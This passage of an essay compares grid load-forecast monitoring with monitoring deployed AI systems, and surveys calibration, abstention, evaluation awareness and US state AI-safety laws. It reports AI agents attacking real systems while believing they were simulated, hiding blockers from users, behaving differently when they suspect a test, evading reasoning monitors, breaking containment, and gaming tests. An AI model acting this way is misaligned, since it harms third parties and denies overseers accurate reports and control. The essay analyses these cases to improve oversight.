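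Another objection is that real disasters make better tests than invented ones. The reply is that real cases are too scarce to cover the possibilities, and that an invented scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of the event. But the tester has to know that structure first. In the load example, a tester who also assumed a straight line below 0°C would have given the model a perfect score.

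The third objection is that developers will tune their models to the published parameters. The proposed defense, keeping some combinations secret, helps against tuning but not against a mistake in the failure operator.

Testers could have built a scenario like Elliott beforehand by combining PJM's records of severe cold, of Christmas and of the mass plant failures in 2014. They could probably have predicted the direction of the forecast error, though its size would have been uncertain. Few people would have written a lockdown scenario in 2019, but testers could still have tried a 10% fall in weekday load with a later morning peak, without naming a cause. That test would not, however, meet the requirement that parameters describe a mechanism.

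## Do general AI systems signal when a task is outside their experience?

PJM's models learn from three years of data, so staff can check whether those years include a freezing Christmas. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its users usually can't check what that collection contains, because the developer rarely discloses it.

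### What "out of distribution" can mean for a language model

A case is out of distribution if it is unlike those in the training data, but almost every prompt is literally new. Even if a writer had only ten plausible choices for each word, there would be 10²⁰ possible 20-word sentences, far more than any collection of text contains. A check for unfamiliar wording would constantly flag requests, most of which the model handles well.

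It makes more sense to ask whether the task is new. A task can be new because the training data contain little about its subject, such as a programming tool released last month, or because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In a well-known riddle, a farmer needs seven crossings to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. If a prompt mentions only the farmer and the goat, one crossing is enough, but a model that has learned the riddle too well may still describe seven. Every word in that prompt is ordinary, as every input was in the example of the university town in October.

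The world can also change after training ends. The question "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different answer after an election, even though the wording is the same. Checking the prompt can't detect this kind of change, called concept shift, just as checking the weather could not detect that a lockdown had changed electricity demand.

After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it further on conversations and on tasks with rewards for good results. A task can be common in the text but rare in these later stages, which makes it harder to say whether the task is outside the model's experience.

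A company that uses a model can compare new requests with earlier ones whose answers it has checked. This would show whether its customers have started asking for different things, but not whether those things are new to the model.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The model gives every possible next token a probability, which is the cheapest signal of doubt. On text like the training data, these probabilities should be fairly accurate. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, the first of two plausible answers is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer probability p, its average training loss is:

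−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so training pushes the stated probability towards the true frequency.

Later training can undo this. Suppose the developer now rewards only correct answers. A model that gives each answer as often as its probability implies is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. Its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward), but much less closely afterwards.

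Even before that stage, the argument applies only to cases like those in the training data, because the loss does nothing to make the probabilities accurate on kinds of questions the data never included.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. The reply is itself generated text, so it is reliable only if training has made it so. Damani, Puri and colleagues tried to train for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They rewarded a model for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model earns more reward by stating its true accuracy than by overstating it.

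This training improved calibration on both familiar kinds of questions and data sets from outside the training domain, while ordinary reward training made calibration worse. This is the most encouraging result for any of these signals under distribution shift. However, the new data sets also consisted of questions with checkable answers, and an agent at work may encounter much larger changes.

### Disagreement and internal activations

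Answers usually vary when a model receives the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count as agreement. With pᵢ for the share of answers in group *i*, it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If ten answers to a question about a date split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four years, H is 1.28. If all ten give the same year, H is 0.

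Agreement among a model's answers has the same weakness as agreement in an ensemble of load models, because the answers share the model's errors. If a model is asked ten times who the prime minister is after an election, all ten answers may name the former one. In the 2025 paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that for models trained only on general text, how often a model gave an answer was a good guide to whether it was correct. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both broke that relationship. Most models in use today use both, so a company would have to test how well agreement predicts accuracy on its own tasks before relying on it.

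A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, may contain information missing from its answer. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from correct and incorrect answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues showed that probes can detect errors well on the data set they were trained on but fail to generalize to others. In some cases the activations indicated the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.

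The probe is itself a trained model, so distribution shift affects it too, and it may fail on the unfamiliar tasks it is meant to flag. Operators also need access to the AI system's activations, which commercial services generally do not provide.

### How often models guess

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the easiest signal to use because it needs no threshold and no access to the model's internals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets of questions that a model should not answer outright, including ones with false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

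Grading may explain part of this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). The threshold is 50% if c is 1 and 90% if c is 9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, criticized existing benchmarks for rewarding guessing when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. On difficult questions, all but three of the models it tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

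The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = 100 × wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The denominator includes questions the model declined, so a model that always guesses scores 100% and one that always admits ignorance scores 0%. The firm tests models at stated effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses to reason before answering.

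The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each developer defines its own settings, so "maximum" at one company needn't mean more computation than "high" at another. A tester would have to run one model at several settings to find out whether extra effort itself changes guessing.

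A low rate doesn't mean that the answers a model does give are more reliable. Consider two invented models that each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 118 | 66 |
| Declined | 82 | 534 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 14% |

A user who gets an answer from either model runs about the same risk that it is wrong. Model A knows more, and the same may be true of GPT-6.2 Astra, since only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate in this test. But Model A is much worse at warning users, because it gave no warning on 118 of the 200 questions it couldn't answer correctly.

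The rates also describe hard questions rather than everyday use. For the October version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were already public or had become too easy for models, and added new ones.

### A missing fact is not a distribution shift

A model can lack a fact even when the question is typical of its training data. Text about minor historical figures is full of birth dates, so a question about a birth date is not unusual, but the model may still answer incorrectly because that particular date appeared once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only on general text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even without distribution shift.

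A model can also fail to signal that a question is outside its experience. If an election after its training brings in a new prime minister, the model may still name the previous one, as thousands of its training documents do, without signalling that the answer is out of date. The load model in the steelworks example failed in the same way.

AA-Omniscience therefore measures only some of the abilities a deployed model needs. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is good evidence that a model can be built to signal when it lacks a fact, but weak evidence that the same model would detect an outdated fact or a change in its surroundings.

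### Agents that misread their surroundings

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It has to interpret both the request and the tools' results, which may contradict the information it was given at the start.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The assessment also criticizes how willing the models were to risk harm, but the incidents are relevant to distribution shift because of how the models interpreted the evidence that conditions had changed.

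An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence suggested it was, but the model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. An observer who saw only the original run would have overestimated how reliably the model recognized the mistake.

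Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. The results therefore contained evidence that the system was real, but the agent discounted it during the task. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real.

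An agent that discounts evidence can keep its initial belief despite strong evidence against it. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because its instructions say so. It then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet should rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. If the agent treats each sign as only 1.2 times as likely, the probability reaches only 2.5%. The initial belief was reasonable in both cases, as PJM's holiday explanation was on the morning of 23 December 2022.

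Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. It was much less likely to proceed when given more clues that nobody had authorized the attack. When Mythos 5 was given clearer but still inconclusive evidence about its situation, it acknowledged possible harm more but changed its behavior little. An agent can detect a change and still carry on, so detection needs to be paired with a rule for what happens next.

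The other signals gave mixed results here. Stated belief was misleading, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company relied on it too heavily in July. Analysis of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, but this evidence is too weak to base an alarm on. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted that reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior in later tests.

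The experiment with separate copies suggests another check, in which a second copy reads the tool results without seeing the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm if it interprets them differently. Both copies would have the same training, so they could make the same mistake, but the second wouldn't have spent hours working from an earlier conclusion. Nobody has shown how many false alarms this check would raise in ordinary work.

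One of the incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million in a first pass for closer review, and found no other cases as serious. Unlike a load forecast, an agent's transcript has no residual, so someone has to decide what to search for.

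### Obstacles left out of the report

Sometimes an agent encounters the change but doesn't tell the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". On most of the company's alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

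Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, and the December file is missing. If the months are roughly equal, a total from the other eleven is about 8% too low. If the agent mentioned the missing file, the user could fix the total in a minute. Otherwise, the user would have no reason to doubt it until the accounts failed to match.

A missing file is a small change in conditions. The agent notices it but doesn't report it, which may be easier to fix than a failure to notice. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Users of the same models in other software may not get that benefit unless they write similar instructions themselves.

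The cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, showed a related problem in a separate test. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on questions about software code because it more often left out key facts. Omitting a fact isn't the same as hiding an obstacle, but both make a response look more complete than it is.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers find most such problems by deliberately building them into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes a test with a broken search tool. Such results predict behavior in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and it may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested.

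Suppose a model hides an obstacle in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of all test runs, the measured rate of hiding is 5.5%. If suspicion rises to 90% of test runs, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, and at 99% it falls to 1.1%, a fivefold drop overall. If the model suspects a test only 5% of the time in real use, its rate there remains about 9.6% throughout.

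Models appear to be growing more suspicious that they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He therefore expects similar scores on the same tests to become less reassuring over time. He also notes that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of evaluations without always saying so, which means that discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would miss some cases. OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

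The bias can run in either direction. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might behave better, or they might wrongly say that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. The replay can't show which they would do, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to real use.

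A model that can tell tests from real use is in effect running a classifier two-sample test on its surroundings. Operators would want this ability for detecting distribution shift, but it also lets the model behave differently when tested. It is unreliable too, since Mythos 5 mistook real systems for simulated ones. Testers can respond by making tests more like real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misbehavior by simulating deployment with Codex traffic from OpenAI's staff. Using real requests removes one clue that the model is being tested, but any tool results the tester has to invent may provide another.

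## Which grid practices carry over to general AI systems, and which do not?

Pre-release tests can't cover every change a model will encounter in use, so companies also have to monitor deployed models, as grid operators do. Some of the grid operators' methods depend on information that a chatbot or an agent doesn't produce. Others would work now, but few companies use them and no law requires them.

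### What each difference rules out

| Load forecasting | General AI systems | Methods ruled out or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| The output is one number per hour | The output can be an essay, a program or a series of actions | Residuals, CUSUM and prediction intervals, unless someone scores the output |
| The operator measures the outcome within hours | Nobody may ever check the outcome | Anything that learns from errors, such as adaptive intervals and Kalman filters |
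| Staff know which three years the model learned from | Developers rarely disclose the training data | Range checks and searches for similar cases in the training data |
| Physical reserves can cover a wrong forecast | People can review only a small share of outputs | Fallbacks that send every doubtful case to a person |

A residual is the difference between two numbers, so a task like summarizing a contract doesn't produce one. A company can instead score each output as acceptable or not and track the failure rate. People can score a sample and a second language model can score every output, but the second model may share the first one's weaknesses. If it overlooks 30% of failures, a true failure rate of 10% will be measured as 7%, though a rise in failures will still be visible as long as the overlooked share stays the same. But if an election makes both models' knowledge out of date, the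 second will approve the first one's wrong answers and the measured rate won't change.

A missing outcome is harder to make up for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the papers it cites describes correct answers for deployed systems as often delayed, costly or unavailable. Without correct answers, a company can check only the inputs and the model's signals of uncertainty, and neither check reliably detects a concept shift.

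A company that can't see a model's training data can use its own earlier requests as the reference instead. It is a bigger problem if the developer replaces the model behind a service, because a jump in errors could then come from the new version or from a change in the world. PJM uses a backcast to separate causes of error, and a company could do something similar by rerunning saved requests on both versions, if the old one is still available. It would have to run each request several times because the answers vary.

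Human review capacity can run out, much as grid reserves can. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 2% to people, who take five minutes on each. It needs about 21 full-time reviewers. If conditions change and the share rises to 20%, it needs about 208. Reviewers are also harder to reassign than reserve megawatts, which are largely interchangeable, because someone who knows tax law can't take over the medical questions.

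A company can stop using its AI system, whereas PJM has to schedule plants every day, however little it trusts the forecast. A chatbot that declines a question usually causes only inconvenience, so abstention is a less disruptive fallback for AI than load shedding is for a grid. This is less true where people depend on the system, for example in a hospital that no longer has the staff to do the work by hand.

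### Which uses resemble load forecasting?

Coding tasks checked by automated tests are similar to grid forecasting. The tests give a result within minutes, and a busy service gets far more results per day than a grid operator gets forecast errors. Suppose 90% of tasks normally pass and a change in a widely used software library lowers this to 80%. With 100 tasks a day, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the fall is 3.3 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise an alarm on about day 2. With only ten checked tasks a day, the standard deviation is 9.5 points and the alarm would take until about day 10.

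But the tests cover only what their writer thought to check, and an agent that can edit them can make them pass without fixing the program. Grid forecasting doesn't have this second problem, because the model can't change the meter.

Grid practice carries over less well to medical triage. A model that predicts which emergency patients need a hospital bed can be checked against admissions the same day. But if doctors send a patient home because the model predicted no bed was needed, the model will seem right because the patient wasn't admitted. A load forecast has much less influence on the load. The hospital would need to check another outcome, such as whether patients return within a few days, which would delay the alarm by that many days.

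By contrast, mistakes in legal advice, research summaries and long projects by agents may come to light only after months, or never. The same model often does both kinds of work, so a good pass rate on code is weak evidence about the quality of its explanations.

### Keeping score in public

PJM posts its forecasts before the outcome is known and reports the errors every month. The nearest AI equivalent is the report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, made these reports mandatory. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that developers must list details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

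These reports describe a model at the time of release, as if PJM published a new forecasting model's accuracy figure once and never updated that figure. The only results the law requires developers to report regularly are summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from internal use of their own models. These summaries go to the state in confidence and don't cover how often deployed models fail.

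A developer or a large user could do much more without waiting for a law. If about 10% of tasks fail, reviewing a random sample of roughly 860 tasks a month would estimate the failure rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per task, the review would be about one person's full-time work. This method works only for tasks that a reviewer can judge, and like MAPE, it is little help in detecting rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks has only an 8% chance of appearing in such a sample.

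Privacy is an obstacle to sharing logs, because they contain people's questions and business secrets. Rao and colleagues cite a paper noting that a company may be unable to share activity logs without its users' consent. That is a reason to withhold transcripts, but companies can still publish rates.

### What the state laws require after an incident

After Winter Storm Elliott, regulators compared the forecasts of eight systems with their actual loads and published the results. For AI, the nearest equivalent begins with a report from the developer itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares New York's law with California's:

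| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public access to the reports | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly summary, without names | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

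The definition of an incident limits these laws more than the deadlines do. In SB 53, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent's failure to mention a missing file in its report would not qualify.

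More serious AI incidents can also fall outside reporting rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said this did not meet the reporting threshold. Near misses on a grid, by contrast, do get attention. PJM and its market monitor both examined the over-forecast of January 2026, although it was harmless. Because near misses are far more common than disasters, a regulator that sees only disasters will learn slowly.

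The reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident. New York's period is 12 days shorter than California's, but Anthropic took about seven months to identify the January 2026 incident in its cybersecurity exercises. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay, though better searches of past transcripts might have.

A developer's report can also be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review the report, but the section on incident reports gives it no explicit power to demand logs or rerun the model. With only such a report, an investigator could not do what FERC did after Elliott. New York's office is better placed because it can make rules that require more reporting. However, SB 53 protects whistleblowers,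 which the RAISE Act does not.

New York is still setting up its AI oversight office, which made its first full-time hire in September, less than four months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement team on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

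Confidential reports also give little help to other states or to companies that use the same model. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. That would help officials, but a hospital using the model would still have to wait for the yearly summary, which leaves out names and may leave out the details the hospital needs. Public incident collections only partly fill the gap because they depend heavily on news coverage, as a workshop participant told Rao and colleagues.

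### Illinois's audits, and what California may add

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, the published documents describing how developers manage catastrophic risks. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need expertise in frontier-model safety and must have no financial conflicts.

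An audit by an outsider with access to internal records is clearly better than a report the developer writes about itself. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover detecting changed conditions after release, a company can pass without monitoring for them. FERC applied a harder test by comparing forecasts with what happened.

Illinois also may not see the full findings. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state, and according to DLA Piper the law gives no state body an explicit right to the complete version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a later law or a court could still require the developer to hand it over. Law firms also disagree about when the duties start. Davis Wright Tremaine's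 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the duty to have a framework, while DLA Piper lists only the audits as starting after January 2027.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for wider incident reporting and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, but the governor has already signed one law on organizations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of AI auditors.

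*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends starting with disclosure because rules written too early could lock in bad policies, and evidence from developers can inform better ones. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence arriving, and the report lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

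### Alert levels and backups

Grid operators know which measurement triggers each emergency step, and their staff practice the steps. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires also contain thresholds, but these concern a model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, so they don't show whether current conditions differ from those in testing. The frameworks must also cover how the developer responds to critical incidents, but the law doesn't mention practice runs.

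Official guidance doesn't fill the gap yet. Rao and colleagues document challenges and repeated calls for guidance but don't prescribe methods. Participants in their workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one said the plan after detecting an anomaly was unclear.

Most public discussion has been about the last step. New York's governor has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch", as Spangler reports, and California's proposed shutdown power is similar. A company that can only run an agent normally or switch it off will hesitate to act on weak evidence. An invented set of levels for an office agent shows what could come in between:

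| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failures in the checked sample reach 1.5 times the normal rate | Staff check three times as many tasks |
| 2 | Failures reach twice the normal rate, or a tool starts returning unfamiliar errors | A person approves payments, deletions and outgoing messages |
| 3 | The agent tries to enter a system outside its assignment | The agent can read files but not change anything |
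| 4 | Staff can't explain or block the attempt | The agent stops |

The company could practice by removing a file or breaking a tool without warning, then timing how long the staff take to reach the right level. Setting the numbers beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to finish the work, matters more than their exact values.

Backups are harder to judge. A company can switch to another developer's model, but the two may have learned from much of the same web text, so they may fail together, like ERCOT's main model and its backup. If the main model fails on 5% of tasks and both fail on 4%, the backup succeeds on only a fifth of the tasks the main model fails. Running both models on the same tasks and checking the results would show how much their failures overlap.

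It should also ask which model each product uses, because products with different names may run on the same model, just as several grid operators share one software vendor. If a popular model fails, many of its customers may switch to the same rival at once. Grids that had planned to import power during Elliott had a similar problem.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

A company can also keep a system running but withdraw it from conditions it handles badly. The driverless-taxi company Waymo did this in November 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a viral video of a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were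 holding back traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, despite the Technopolis headline, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts freeway service in five of the 13 areas where Waymo operates, while Potter puts the total at 15. Rides on city streets continued. Freeway testing with trained specialists also continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*.

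This fallback works even if the car doesn't recognize that it is in an unfamiliar situation, because the software can use a map to plan a route around freeways. But "freeway" is only a rough stand-in for construction. The ban covers thousands of miles of freeway without any construction, and it does nothing about construction on city streets.

The warning also came late, and it came from incidents instead of an alarm in the cars. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, so Waymo's first repair was evidently not enough. The department now requires proof of effective correction before the ban ends. Such a condition is useful in any fallback rule, because it is easy to return to normal too soon, after a quiet week that didn't test the problem. Waymo's decision to pause elsewhere makes sense because a fault in shared software can affect cars in other states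 too. Grid operators worry about vendor concentration for the same reason.

Topics make poor boundaries for a language model. A model told to avoid medical questions still has to decide whether a question about diet is medical. Permissions are much closer to a map of freeways, because software outside the model can block payments or internet access. But someone has to check that the block works, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises showed.

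### How far should the comparison go?

The best objection to the comparison is that a language model, unlike a load model, can read about a change in conditions. It could have read the Indian prime minister's request to switch off the lights, noted that no earlier Sunday was like it and asked the grid operator what to expect. The people running a language model can also tell it about a new rule in one sentence, without retraining it or waiting for errors. An agent with a search tool can look up who won an election.

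These abilities should make some shifts easier to handle than anything PJM faced in 2020. A company that copies the grid's statistical methods should therefore also use the simplest option, which is to instruct the model to report anything unexpected. But a model that can reason about new conditions doesn't always do so. Claude Mythos 5, for example, explained away the evidence that it was attacking real systems. Grid forecasters could read and reason too, and PJM's still lowered their forecast for the second day of Elliott. Requests for help also take up reviewers' time.

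Adversarial users also weaken the comparison with grid forecasting. Weather doesn't adapt to an input check, but a person who wants a model to do something forbidden can reword the request until it looks ordinary. If a check catches 90% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 30 wordings has a 96% chance of getting at least one through. A check that works well against accidental shifts may be of little use against deliberate ones, so a company has to test it with people who are trying to defeat it.

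Adversaries also change what a company can safely publish. PJM can announce that its model does badly in sudden freezes without making a freeze more likely, but if an AI developer announces which wording defeats its safeguards, more people will use that wording. This risk justifies some of the secrecy in the California and New York laws, though mostly for a limited time. Software companies routinely publish the details of a security flaw once they have fixed it, and AI developers could do the same with their incidents.
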